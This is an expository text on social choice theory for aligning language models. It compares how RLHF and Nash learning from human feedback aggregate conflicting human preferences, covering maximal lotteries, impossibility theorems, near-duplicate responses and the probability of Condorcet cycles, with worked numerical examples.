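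If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the response with the highest reward beats all the others, and both RLHF and NLHF converge on it as the KL penalty vanishes. In the five-labeller example, however, RLHF always gives y1 and NLHF always gives y3. Neither method preserves both the majority's and the minority's first choices.

A Condorcet cycle does not always produce a mixed policy, as Liu and colleagues show with an example of four responses. Each entry in the table is the share of people who prefer the response in the row to the response in the column.

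| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y2 | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

The responses y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, so no reward can capture this population's preferences. However, y4 beats all three, so NLHF always gives y4. RLHF would do the same if annotators compared all pairs equally often, because y4 also has the highest Borda score. NLHF mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, so a cycle alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely under their random model as the number of responses grows.

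### Which responses the lottery can include

To find out which responses can appear in a mixed policy, Liu and colleagues divide all the responses into ordered groups. Theorem 3.5 states that, without ties, there is exactly one way to do this so that:

- each group is either a single response or a set of responses with a cycle running through all of them;
- every response in a group beats every response in all later groups.

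Such groups exist because every response outside the longest cycle either beats all of its members or loses to all of them. If an outside response z beat some members and lost to others, then somewhere in the cycle one member would beat z and z would beat the next. Inserting z between them would make a longer cycle, which is impossible.

Any response that beats the whole cycle must also beat any response that loses to the whole cycle. Otherwise, adding both responses would again make a longer cycle. The cycle therefore forms one group, with the responses that beat it above and those that lose to it below. Repeating the procedure on the responses above and on those below produces the remaining groups. If there is no cycle, every group is a single response and the groups form an ordinary ranking.

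The top group is the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. It contains all three responses in the 40/30/30 population, but only y4 in the four-response example above, where the other three responses form the next group down.

Theorem 3.6 states that an equilibrium policy gives only responses from the Smith set. Suppose that a policy π gives responses outside the set with probability s > 0. If s is 1, any response in the Smith set beats π. Otherwise, removing the outside responses and scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion gives a new policy. With probability 1 − s, π gives a response from the Smith set, drawn from the same distribution as the new policy's response, so the two are evenly matched. With probability s, π gives an outside response, and a majority prefers the new policy's response. The new policy therefore beats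 π more than half the time, so π cannot be an equilibrium policy.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set to answer the objection that no single text is likely to beat every other possible text. There may be no best summary of the French Revolution, for example, but there could be a set of good ones that each beat every response outside it. The set is less useful when it is larger. When one long cycle runs through all the responses, the Smith set contains every response, and Theorem 3.6 excludes nothing.

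A response in the Smith set may still have zero probability. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the pairwise shares are as follows.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1, so all four responses belong to the Smith set. Yet the only equilibrium assigns probability one third to each of y1, y2 and y3, and zero to y4. Against this mixture, y4 wins only 4/9 of the time.

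The omission can affect many people. Three groups of equal size would produce exactly these shares if they held the rankings y4 y1 y2 y3, y2 y3 y4 y1, and y3 y1 y2 y4. A third of the population then ranks y4 first, but the model never gives it. The model gives y1 a third of the time, although nobody ranks it first.

Maximal lotteries also tend to give positive probability to only a few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which the average was fewer than four, even with up to 30 options available. They contrast this with random dictatorship, which gives every option some probability in almost all elections.

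### How little "mixed" guarantees

A mixed policy gives at least two responses with positive probability, however small. Without ties, a mixed equilibrium must use at least three responses, because if it used only two, always giving the better one would beat it.

The simplest difficult case has only two responses. If 51% of people prefer y1 and 49% prefer y2, then y1 is a Condorcet winner and NLHF always gives it. If two people in a hundred switch from y1 to y2, NLHF always gives y2. So NLHF can ignore almost half the population on closely divided questions, where preserving both views seems most important.

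Even when majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery can give little probability to a large minority's first choice. Suppose 49% of people rank y1, y2, y3, another 49% rank y2, y3, y1, and the remaining 2% rank y3, y1, y2. Then y1 beats y2 by 0.02, y2 beats y3 by 0.96, and y3 beats y1 by 0.02. The formula gives y1 a probability of 96% and the others 2% each. This policy counts as mixed, yet it strongly favors y1 over y2, which just as many people rank first.

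These cases qualify an argument that Munos and colleagues make for NLHF. In their example, three groups of almost equal size each care about a different pair of responses, and their preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes can make RLHF switch entirely from one response to another, while the NLHF equilibrium changes only slightly. This stability depends on the cycle. If the change creates or replaces a Condorcet winner, as in the 51/49 case, the NLHF equilibrium can jump too.

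Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that the guarantees depend little on the size of each majority. They replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with a function of it and examine which functions preserve the results. NLHF still picks the Condorcet winner whenever the function gives y a lower payoff for losing to y′ than for tying, and at least as high a payoff for winning as for tying. If the game also stays symmetric, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set and is mixed whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

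For example, developers could count every majority win as +1 and every loss as −1. For the 40/30/30 population, the probabilities would then be one third each instead of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both policies satisfy the same guarantees, so the guarantees don't determine how often the model should give each response. They do make NLHF robust to some errors, since they still hold if the preference model gets the size of a majority wrong but the winner right. In a 51/49 contest, however, an error of two percentage points can change the result completely.

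### What a KL penalty changes

The contrast between a mixed NLHF policy and a collapsed RLHF policy holds in the limit as the KL penalty goes to zero, but in practice both methods usually include a penalty. In the penalized version of NLHF that Halpern and colleagues give, each model's payoff is its win rate minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

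When the rival's policy is fixed, each response's win rate against it acts as a reward, so the solution for RLHF applies here too. At the equilibrium, the rival's policy is also π, and therefore

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The table compares the two methods when the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. The percentages are the probabilities of y1, y2 and, where there are three responses, y3.

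| Penalty | RLHF, 40/30/30 | NLHF, 40/30/30 | RLHF, 51/49 | NLHF, 51/49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 75%, 20%, 5% | 43%, 27%, 31% | 60%, 40% | 52%, 48% |
| τ = 0.01 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 41%, 20%, 39% | 98%, 2% | 73%, 27% |
| τ → 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 40%, 20%, 40% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

The same τ affects the two methods by different amounts, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while rewards have no fixed range. But the table shows that a penalty can make either method give several responses, and that in the 51/49 case both methods converge to a single response as the penalty approaches zero.

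Liu and colleagues argue that the limit is informative because developers typically use a small τ, but they acknowledge that developers usually stop training before it converges, so real RLHF models collapse only partially. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a different reason not to rely on the penalty. The penalty keeps answers varied by pulling the model towards the reference policy, whose probabilities are not guaranteed to match what people want. In the 40/30/30 population, NLHF still gives varied answers without that pull, because the variety comes from people's preferences.

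## Which impossibility theorems does randomising avoid, and which remain?

Many impossibility theorems in voting theory assume that a rule returns a winner, a set of tied winners or a ranking. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, and some conditions that conflict for ordinary rules are compatible for lotteries. Other conflicts remain, and a guarantee about a lottery may not hold for the single response a user receives. In the 40/30/30 population, for example, no policy beats the maximal lottery on average, but whichever response the model draws, a majority would have preferred a different one.

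### Merging groups and adding duplicates

Brandl and colleagues study two conditions that conflict for ordinary rules. Under the first, population-consistency, a rule that chooses the same lottery for each of two separate groups must also choose that lottery for the two groups combined.

The second condition, composition-consistency, concerns duplicates, which voting theorists call clones. Responses are clones if nobody ranks any other response between them. Adding a clone must leave the probabilities of all other responses unchanged, and the rule must divide the clones' joint probability as it would if they were the only options. Cloning-consistency is a weaker condition that does not restrict how the rule divides that probability.

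Suppose that the 40/30/30 population also considers a paraphrase of y3. Everyone ranks it next to y3, and 60% prefer the original. The maximal lottery still gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and gives the paraphrase probability 0. But the Borda winner changes from y1 to y2. Because y2 beats both y3 and its paraphrase by 70% to 30%, y2's Borda score rises to 0.57, while y1's falls to 0.50.

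Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule that returns a set of tied winners can satisfy both conditions. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) give a short proof that needs only cloning-consistency. They construct six populations in which y1 and y2 must both be among the winners. One is an evenly split cycle, where symmetry forces all three responses to tie. In another, half the people rank y1, y2, y3 and half rank y2, y1, y3, so y1 and y2 tie ahead of y3. By population-consistency, y1 and y2 must then tie in every mixture of the six populations. Some of these mixtures would stay tied after any sufficiently small change in people's preferences, which contradicts the proof's assumption that a small change can always break a tie.

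Lotteries avoid the contradiction because they are more specific than sets of winners. The only maximal lottery for the even cycle gives each response a probability of one third. In the other population, every maximal lottery gives y3 zero probability. The two populations therefore have no maximal lottery in common, so population-consistency places no constraint on the result when they merge.

Both conditions therefore still apply in full, and only the requirement to return a set of winners is relaxed. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both conditions. Their theorem also assumes, among other things, that the rule treats all people equally and that the number of possible responses is unlimited. Brandl and Brandt show that other rules can meet their version of the conditions when the number of responses is finite, as it is for a model with a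 cap on response length, but they report that any such rule must still choose approximately maximal lotteries.

Population-consistency also gives a reason to use the actual majority margins. Shi and colleagues found that many other payoffs, including one that counts every majority win as +1, preserve the basic guarantees of Nash learning. Consider a second population, equal in size to the first, in which 40% rank y1, y3, y2, 30% rank y3, y2, y1, and 30% rank y2, y1, y3. Its cycle runs in the opposite direction. The +1 payoff gives each response a probability of one third in both populations. But in the combined population, y1 beats each of the others with 55% support, so the same payoff always selects y1, which violates population-consistency. The actual margins give the two populations different lotteries, so the condition does not apply to this case.

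### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Arrow's theorem concerns collective rankings. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) instead study collective preferences between lotteries. They keep unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives and require equal treatment of all people, but they drop transitivity, so the collective preference may contain cycles.

In its place, they require continuity and convexity. Continuity means that a small enough change to a lottery cannot undo a strict preference. Convexity means, for example, that if two lotteries are both better than a third, a mixture of the two is also better than the third. Together, these properties guarantee a best lottery even when the preference contains cycles.

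Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four responses and a sufficiently varied set of permitted preferences, Arrow's conditions are then compatible only if individuals compare lotteries in one way. A person must prefer lottery p to lottery q whenever they are more likely to prefer a response drawn from p to one drawn from q than the reverse. With at least five responses, the only collective preference that meets the conditions adds up these individual comparisons with equal weights, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

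This restriction excludes strength of preference. Someone who ranks y1 above y2 and y2 above y3 must be indifferent between always getting y2 and an even chance of y1 or y3. If y3 were dangerous medical advice, many people would surely choose y2. Expected utility can represent that choice, but allowing it brings back the impossibility, even if the collective preference need not be transitive. The impossibility is avoided when each person sorts the responses into just two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable. Arrow's conditions then lead to approval voting, which ranks responses by how many people accept them.

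The required comparisons can also make one person's preferences cyclic. Someone who ranks four responses a, b, c, d from best to worst would prefer c for certain to a lottery that gives a with probability 0.4 and d with probability 0.6. They would prefer that lottery to a second one that gives b with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4, because the first has the better draw 40% of the time and the worse draw 36% of the time. Yet they would prefer the second lottery to c. Brandl and Brandt cite an experimental study by Butler and Pogrebna that found significant evidence of such preferences, so the assumption has some empirical support, but it remains doubtful when some responses could do serious harm.

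Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite this theorem when they say that only maximal lotteries meet the key requirements of Arrow's theorem "in a stochastic setting". The claim depends on the restriction on how people compare lotteries.

The theorem still allows a majority to prefer some alternative to the maximal lottery. In the 40/30/30 population, the 40% who rank y3 last prefer the lottery to always getting y3. The 30% who rank y3 first prefer y3, and so do the 30% who rank y2, y3, y1, because the lottery gives them something worse than y3 with probability 0.4 and something better with probability only 0.2. A 60% majority would therefore vote to replace the lottery with y3. The lottery still ties with y3 on average, because its supporters gain from it more often than its opponents lose. Brandt (2017) notes in *Rolling the Dice* that without a Condorcet winner, some majority would vote to replace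 any lottery.

### When the collective ranking is random

Randomisation can also preserve transitivity if a rule draws an entire ranking at random, because every ranking it draws is free of cycles. Barberà and Sonnenschein (1978), in *Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings*, studied such rules, and McLennan (1980), in *Randomized preference aggregation*, continued their work. Both papers apply independence to the probabilities, so that the chance of y ranking above y′ depends only on how individuals order those two. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, reports that this condition and unanimity together essentially leave only random dictatorship, in which some people may have a higher chance of being the dictator than others.

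An evenly balanced cycle of preferences shows why such a rule cannot favour majorities more strongly. Suppose two thirds of people support each of the statements "y1 over y2", "y2 over y3" and "y3 over y1". No single ranking agrees with all three, so a rule that treats the responses alike can give each statement a probability of at most two thirds. Random dictatorship gives each exactly two thirds. Majority rule would make all three certain, which is impossible.

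Randomising relaxes Arrow's requirement of a single, definite collective ranking. Every ranking drawn is transitive and respects unanimity, but independence holds only for the probabilities. A single draw may also reproduce the ranking of someone in a tiny minority.

Random dictatorship requires knowing people's first choices, which pairwise shares do not generally determine. Sprumont considers rules that use only the pairwise shares and choose between any two responses in proportion to their support. No such rule can both depend only on comparisons among the available responses and ensure that adding a response never raises the probability of another.

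### Strategic answers

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever raise their expected utility by giving a false ranking. For deterministic rules with at least three possible outcomes, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that only a dictatorship is strategyproof. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended the analysis to lotteries.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of simple schemes, each of which either uses only one person's ranking or restricts the outcome to two fixed alternatives. One such rule draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. This rule is strategyproof but may return something that everyone ranks below a third alternative. Gibbard also proved that if a rule must never do that, and there are at least three alternatives, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. If the rule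 must also treat everyone equally, only random dictatorship remains.

Randomising therefore removes the permanent dictator, but once the rule has drawn a person, that person's first choice alone determines the response.

Gibbard also considered a stronger form of efficiency, which requires that no other lottery give everyone higher expected utility. Suppose half the people rank y1, y2, y3 and half rank y3, y2, y1, and everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.9 and 0. Random dictatorship picks y1 or y3 with equal probability, so everyone's expected utility is 0.5, but always picking y2 would give everyone 0.9. Gibbard proved that, with at least three alternatives, a strategyproof rule can always avoid such losses only if it has a fixed dictator.

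Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. Suppose the 40/30/30 population consists of ten people, and one of the four who rank y1, y2, y3 falsely puts y2 first. The lottery changes from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The lie moves probability from y3, that person's least favourite response, to both y1 and y2, so that person benefits whatever their exact utilities.

Brandl and colleagues report that nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery when there is a Condorcet winner. This is true if people compare lotteries in the way the Arrow result requires, but not for every utility function. Suppose three people rank y3 y1 y2, y1 y3 y2, and y2 y1 y3, which makes y1 the Condorcet winner. If the first person reports y3 y2 y1 instead, a cycle appears and each response gets a probability of one third. The first person would gain from this if they cared far more about getting y3 than about avoiding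 y2.

Brandt regards Gibbard's standard as very strict because one contrived utility function can make a rule fail it. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* proposes requiring only that people whose utility functions belong to a specified set cannot gain by lying. Maximal lotteries would still be open to manipulation in the ten-person example, because the lie benefits the person under every utility function that fits their ranking. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, found that rules that limit the role of chance and respect unanimity are either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

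### Comparing three rules

The table compares maximal lotteries and random dictatorship with maximal Borda, the rule that RLHF follows in the idealised case without a KL penalty. It assumes that everyone has a strict ranking.

| Property | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship | Maximal Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency: never gives a response that everyone ranks below another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
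| Monotonicity: moving a response up a ranking never lowers its probability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency: always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Yes | No | No |
| Strategyproofness for individuals | No | Yes | No |
| Cloning-consistency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Composition-consistency | Yes | No | No |

Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency hold for every response the model draws. The other properties concern the probabilities, so a user who asks only once cannot observe them.

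The ten-person example also shows that maximal lotteries fail monotonicity. When one person moved y1 down, its probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5, so restoring their true ranking would move y1 up but lower its probability. Random dictatorship and Borda avoid this failure. Under random dictatorship, moving a response up never reduces the number of people who rank it first. Under Borda, it raises that response's score and lowers the scores of those it passes.

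In the five-labeller example, the classical Borda scores are 7 for y1 and 6 for y3. One of the three people who rank y3, y1, y2 can create a tie by falsely ranking y1 last, so maximal Borda can also be manipulated.

Random dictatorship fails composition-consistency because it considers only first choices. In the earlier example of y3 and its paraphrase, suppose the 30% who rank y3 first all prefer the paraphrase, while everyone else prefers the original. Random dictatorship then gives the paraphrase the whole 30% probability and the original none. If these two were the only options, it would choose the original 70% of the time.

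By Gibbard's theorem, no rule that treats people equally can satisfy all three of Pareto efficiency, Condorcet consistency and strategyproofness, so developers must choose which to give up. Brandt illustrates the choice with three people, two of whom prefer one option and one another. Majority rule satisfies an average of two thirds of them and random dictatorship only five ninths, but random dictatorship gives the minority a chance of getting the option it prefers.

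### When duplicates are not exact

The guarantees about clones require that nobody rank another response between two duplicates. Real paraphrases rarely meet this condition, because a paraphrase may be slightly clearer or longer than the original, and a few people may like it much less.

A small departure can have a large effect on a maximal lottery. Suppose 51% of people prefer y1 to y2, so the lottery always gives y1. A paraphrase of y1 then produces these rankings:

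- 49% rank the paraphrase first, then y1, then y2;
- 38% rank y2 first, then y1, then the paraphrase;
- 11% rank y2 first, then the paraphrase, then y1;
- 2% rank y1 first, then y2, then the paraphrase.

Only the last 2% rank y2 between y1 and its paraphrase. If they had ranked the paraphrase just after y1, the two versions would be clones, and y2 would still have zero probability. With their actual ranking, 51% prefer y1 to y2, 51% prefer y2 to the paraphrase, and 60% prefer the paraphrase to y1. These preferences form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives y2 a probability of 83% and y1 and its paraphrase 8% each.

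Random dictatorship is much more stable, giving y2 a probability of 49% both before and after the paraphrase is added. In general, adding a near-duplicate can lower another response's probability by no more than the share of people who rank the near-duplicate first and prefer that response to the original. Maximal lotteries are most sensitive to a paraphrase when opinion is closely divided. If y1 had led y2 by 70% to 30%, a paraphrase that 2% of people ranked below y2 would still beat y2 easily, and y2's probability would stay at zero.

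Near-duplicates matter more for language models than for elections because the model generates the candidates. Halpern and colleagues explain that sampled responses tend to cluster around a few answers, with variations in wording, order or length. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates are harder to find. The number of variants of each answer may depend more on sampling and filtering than on what people want.

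Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a reweighting that gives reward models some protection against near-duplicates. A similar requirement for lotteries would limit how much a near-duplicate can change the other responses' probabilities. The 51/49 example shows that maximal lotteries do not meet this requirement.

### Can one policy satisfy every group's moral constraints?

A different kind of impossibility arises when people reject some responses outright. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single policy can satisfy all groups with conflicting moral constraints, unless it does so in a degenerate way such as refusing to answer. They make three assumptions:

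- each group classifies every response to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable;
- for some prompt, one group accepts a response that another group rejects;
- at least one group accepts each response that the policy gives.

A policy achieves universal moral alignment if every group accepts every response that has positive probability.

The impossibility does not follow from these assumptions. In the family-quarrel example, suppose one group accepts y1 and y2, and another accepts y2 and y3. They disagree about y1 and y3, but a model that always gives y2 satisfies both groups. The argument needs a stronger assumption, that for some prompt no substantive response is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues appear to intend this, since they also describe the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint". The third assumption does not rule out refusals either, because every group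 might accept one.

With the stronger assumption, the result follows directly, and a stochastic policy does not avoid it. Everyone must accept every response in the mixture, so randomising cannot help if no single response is acceptable to everyone. It can even reduce the number of groups satisfied. If each of three groups accepts only its own response, always giving y1 satisfies one group, while randomising over all three responses satisfies none.

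Habib and colleagues then relax the standard. Each group now rates responses from 0 to 1 and accepts a policy if its average rating reaches a threshold τ. Suppose each group gives its preferred response a rating of 1 and all others a low rating ε, which is below τ. If π is the probability of the group's preferred response, the group accepts the policy when

π + (1 − π)ε ≥ τ, or equivalently π ≥ (τ − ε)/(1 − ε).

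When each group prefers a different response, a policy can satisfy them all if and only if these minimum probabilities add up to no more than 1. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, each group's preferred response needs a probability of at least one third. An equal lottery over three responses therefore satisfies three groups, although any single response satisfies only one. No policy can satisfy four such groups, because their minimum probabilities add up to 4/3.

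Habib and colleagues prove only that an equal mixture fails every group when there are too many groups. When thresholds differ, an unequal mixture may satisfy every group even if an equal one does not. For example, with ε = 0.1 and thresholds of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.28, the groups need probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. An equal mixture fails the first group, but probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy all three.

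Whether a lottery helps therefore depends on whether groups judge the average or each response. Judging the average may be reasonable for differences in tone or emphasis, but it fits moral prohibitions poorly. A group that considers an answer seriously wrong is unlikely to excuse it just because the model usually says something else.

Developers cannot tell from ordinary comparison data which case applies, because annotators must pick a winner even when they find both responses unacceptable. Habib and colleagues recommend also recording which responses people accept and which they would veto. Developers could then check whether any response is acceptable to everyone before resorting to a lottery.

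## How likely are majority cycles, and how likely is it that no response wins?

Reward scores fail when majority preferences form a cycle, and Nash learning gives more than one response only when there is no Condorcet winner. How often either happens depends on how people's rankings vary. Liu and colleagues calculate both probabilities for a panel of labellers who rank responses at random. As the number of responses grows, cycles become almost certain and Condorcet winners become rare. These results describe small panels ranking many responses, and the probabilities can be very different for large populations.

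### Two models of random rankings

Under impartial culture, each labeller independently draws one of the n! possible rankings with equal probability. This assumes that no response is better than any other, which Liu and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

The Luce model gives each response a positive weight λ, so some responses can be better than others. A labeller picks the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If y1, y2 and y3 have weights 3, 2 and 1, y1 comes first with probability 3/6, and y2 then comes second with probability 2/3. The ranking y1, y2, y3 therefore has probability 1/3, while the reverse ranking has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. If all weights are equal, the Luce model becomes impartial culture.

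The theorems about the Luce model assume that every weight lies between two fixed positive numbers, A and B, however many responses there are.

### Why cycles become almost certain

Under impartial culture with at least three labellers and three responses, Liu and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.2) that

P(there is a Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on m or n.

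The proof is easiest to follow with three labellers. Together they can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways. A majority cycle occurs only if their rankings are y1 y2 y3, y2 y3 y1 and y3 y1 y2, or the reverses of these. Each set of rankings can be assigned to the labellers in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, a probability of 1/18.

We can split the n responses into separate groups of three. The order within one group is independent of the order within another, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. This is 15% for 100 responses and 0.3% for 300. The probability that there is no cycle at all is lower, because most triples are not among these groups. For example, ten responses form only three separate groups but 120 triples, of which 6.7 are cyclic on average.

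The argument is slightly different for four labellers because they cannot produce a three-way cycle. Each of the three majorities would need at least three votes, for a total of nine, but each labeller's ranking can support at most two of the three, for a total of eight. The proof therefore uses groups of four responses.

Theorem 2.3 extends the result to the Luce model, but c₁ and c₂ then depend on m, A and B. For panels of three, or of five or more, the proof shows only that a given triple is cyclic with probability at least (A²/6B²)^m. With five labellers and B = 2A, that minimum is about one in eight million, so the bound is uninformative until there are tens of millions of responses.

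Cycles are much less common with three responses. Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, and found that about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

### Why a winner becomes rare

A population can have both a cycle and a Condorcet winner, so the probability of a winner needs its own theorem. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed panel of at least three labellers under the Luce model, this probability is of order

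n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to powers of log n. The notation ⌈m/2⌉ means m/2 rounded up.

| Labellers | ⌈m/2⌉ | Order of the probability | Effect of 100 times as many responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | Divides it by 10 |
| 4 | 2 | n^(−1) | Divides it by 100 |
| 5 | 3 | n^(−2/3) | Divides it by about 22 |

An example with three labellers and 10,000 equally good responses shows where the exponent comes from. A rival defeats y1 if at least two labellers prefer the rival. If y1 is in the top 1% of two labellers' rankings, each of them prefers about 100 rivals to it, and on average their two lists share only one rival. So y1 has a reasonable chance of winning only if it is in roughly the top 1% of all three rankings. The probability of this is one in a million, so with 10,000 responses, the probability that some response wins is about 1% times a constant.

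The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls faster for four labellers than for five because a Condorcet winner must beat every other response by a strict majority. With four labellers, a single two-two tie is enough to rule a response out.

These ties affect what the theorem implies for Nash learning, because the result that a missing winner forces a mixed policy assumes that no two responses tie. If y1 ties with one rival and beats all the others, it is not a Condorcet winner, but always giving y1 is still an equilibrium strategy. Under impartial culture with four labellers, the argument above shows that the probability that some response is unbeaten is at most of order n^(−1/3), because three labellers must now agree to defeat a response. Mixed policies therefore still become the rule as n grows, but much more slowly than one would expect from the n^(−1) rate.

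### How the proof works

The labellers' rankings are hard to analyse directly because each place depends on the places above it. Liu and colleagues replace them with independent random scores. Each labeller gives response i a waiting time drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λi, then ranks the responses from the shortest wait to the longest. Response i has the shortest wait with probability λi divided by the sum of all the rates. Because exponential waiting times are memoryless, the same rule applies to the remaining responses at each later place, so the rankings follow the Luce model exactly.

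Next, fix a candidate y1 and let Nj be the set of responses that labeller j prefers to it. Write l for ⌈m/2⌉. If y1 is a Condorcet winner, no response can belong to l of these sets, so the l largest sets have no response in common. The proof bounds the probability of this in two steps.

1. Suppose that the product of the sizes of the l largest sets is at least n^(l−1)(log n)². If the sets were random, they would have at least (log n)² responses in common on average. The probability that they have none falls faster than any power of n.
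2. The product can also be smaller than this, but only if y1 ranks unusually high with all m labellers. Under equal weights, the size of each set is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n, so the average of 1/size, ignoring empty sets, is about (log n)/n. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, then shows that such high rankings have a probability of order n^(−m/l), up to logarithms.

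Summing these probabilities over about n candidates gives n^(1−m/l). For the matching lower bound, Liu and colleagues consider the event that every labeller gives y1 a very short waiting time. This event has probability of order n^(−m/l), and when it happens, y1 wins with at least a fixed positive probability.

### What was already known

Robert May proved in 1971 that, under impartial culture, a winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, credits May with showing that the probability is about 2.78/√n for three voters and n responses, and extends the result to every odd number of voters. With three voters and 1,000 responses, the probability is about 9%.

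Liu and colleagues say that May's rate for three voters lacked a matching lower bound, but both Sauermann and *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credit May with the exact order. Liu and colleagues make a clearer advance by extending the result to unequal weights, which Sauermann's proof does not cover. They also allow an even number of labellers.

In their simulations close to impartial culture, the frequency with which the favoured response won declined at the predicted rate. The simulations gave the favoured response a weight of up to 1.65 and all the others a weight of 1, used three to six labellers and between 100 and 400 responses, and ran a million trials for each setting. They did not cover populations in which responses differ greatly in quality.

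The upper bound is far too loose to estimate the probability. With three labellers, equal weights and n = 1,000, the first of its three terms is about 1.3 million and the third is about 3 × 10³⁶. The bound falls below 1, the maximum for any probability, only when n reaches about 10³⁰. The lower bound for the same case is about 0.01%, far below the 9% from May's formula. The theorem establishes how fast the probability falls, but gives no useful estimate for any realistic number of responses.

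Liu and colleagues also allow k of the m labellers to hold arbitrary rankings, even coordinated ones, provided these do not depend on the other labellers' draws. A winner still becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows if k is less than m − ⌈m/2⌉. This condition allows no arbitrary labellers out of three, one out of five, and 49 out of 101. With 49 out of 101, however, the guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/51), so halving the bound takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many responses.

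### Small panels and large populations

The theorems hold the number of labellers fixed while the number of responses grows. Reversing this gives a very different result for the Luce model. In the race between waiting times, yi beats yj with probability

P(yi ≻ yj) = λi/(λi + λj) = 1/(1 + exp(−(log λi − log λj))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ, so when the weights differ, the population the labellers come from has no cycles, and its Condorcet winner is the response with the highest weight. The cycles in Theorem 2.3 therefore come from sampling a few people, each of whom draws a noisy ranking.

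For a fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel almost always reproduces the population's majorities. Suppose there are ten responses and each has 1.5 times the weight of the next, so neighbouring responses split people 60 to 40. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the probability that a panel of m people gets any given majority wrong is at most exp(−0.02m). There are 45 pairs, so with 421 labellers the probability of one or more wrong majorities is below 1%. If all the majorities are right, the panel has no cycles and the response with the most weight wins.

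Liu and colleagues find it surprising that even a strongly favoured response is unlikely to win as the number of responses grows. Suppose y1 has ten times the weight of each of 1,000 rivals. Each labeller prefers y1 to a given rival with probability 91%, so the majority of a three-labeller panel prefers the rival with probability 2.3%, and on average 23 rivals beat y1. With 101 labellers, the chance that any rival beats y1 is negligible.

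The following table shows the probability that a panel's majorities over three responses form a cycle. The first two populations follow the models above, and the third is the 40/30/30 population.

| Population | 3 labellers | 101 labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 5.6% | About 9% |
| Luce model with weights 3, 2 and 1 | 3.3% | Below 0.1% |
| 40/30/30 | 22% | 98% |

As the panel grows, cycles become less likely in the Luce population, where they arise only from sampling, and more likely in the 40/30/30 population, where the population's own majorities form a cycle. Impartial culture lies between the two because every pair of responses splits the population exactly in half, so chance decides the panel's majorities at any size. For three responses, a formula in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives each a 30.4% probability of winning in the limit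 of large panels, which leaves about 9% for a cycle.

Sauermann shows that the probability of a winner depends heavily on the distribution of rankings. A winner is certain if everyone always draws the same ranking. A winner is least likely if people draw from the n rankings that start at different points of one fixed cycle, such as y1 y2 y3, y2 y3 y1 and y3 y1 y2. With 1,000 responses and three voters, the probability of a winner is 0.3% in that case, compared with 9% under impartial culture. Sauermann expects real choices to produce winners more often than impartial culture does, because some options are better than others.

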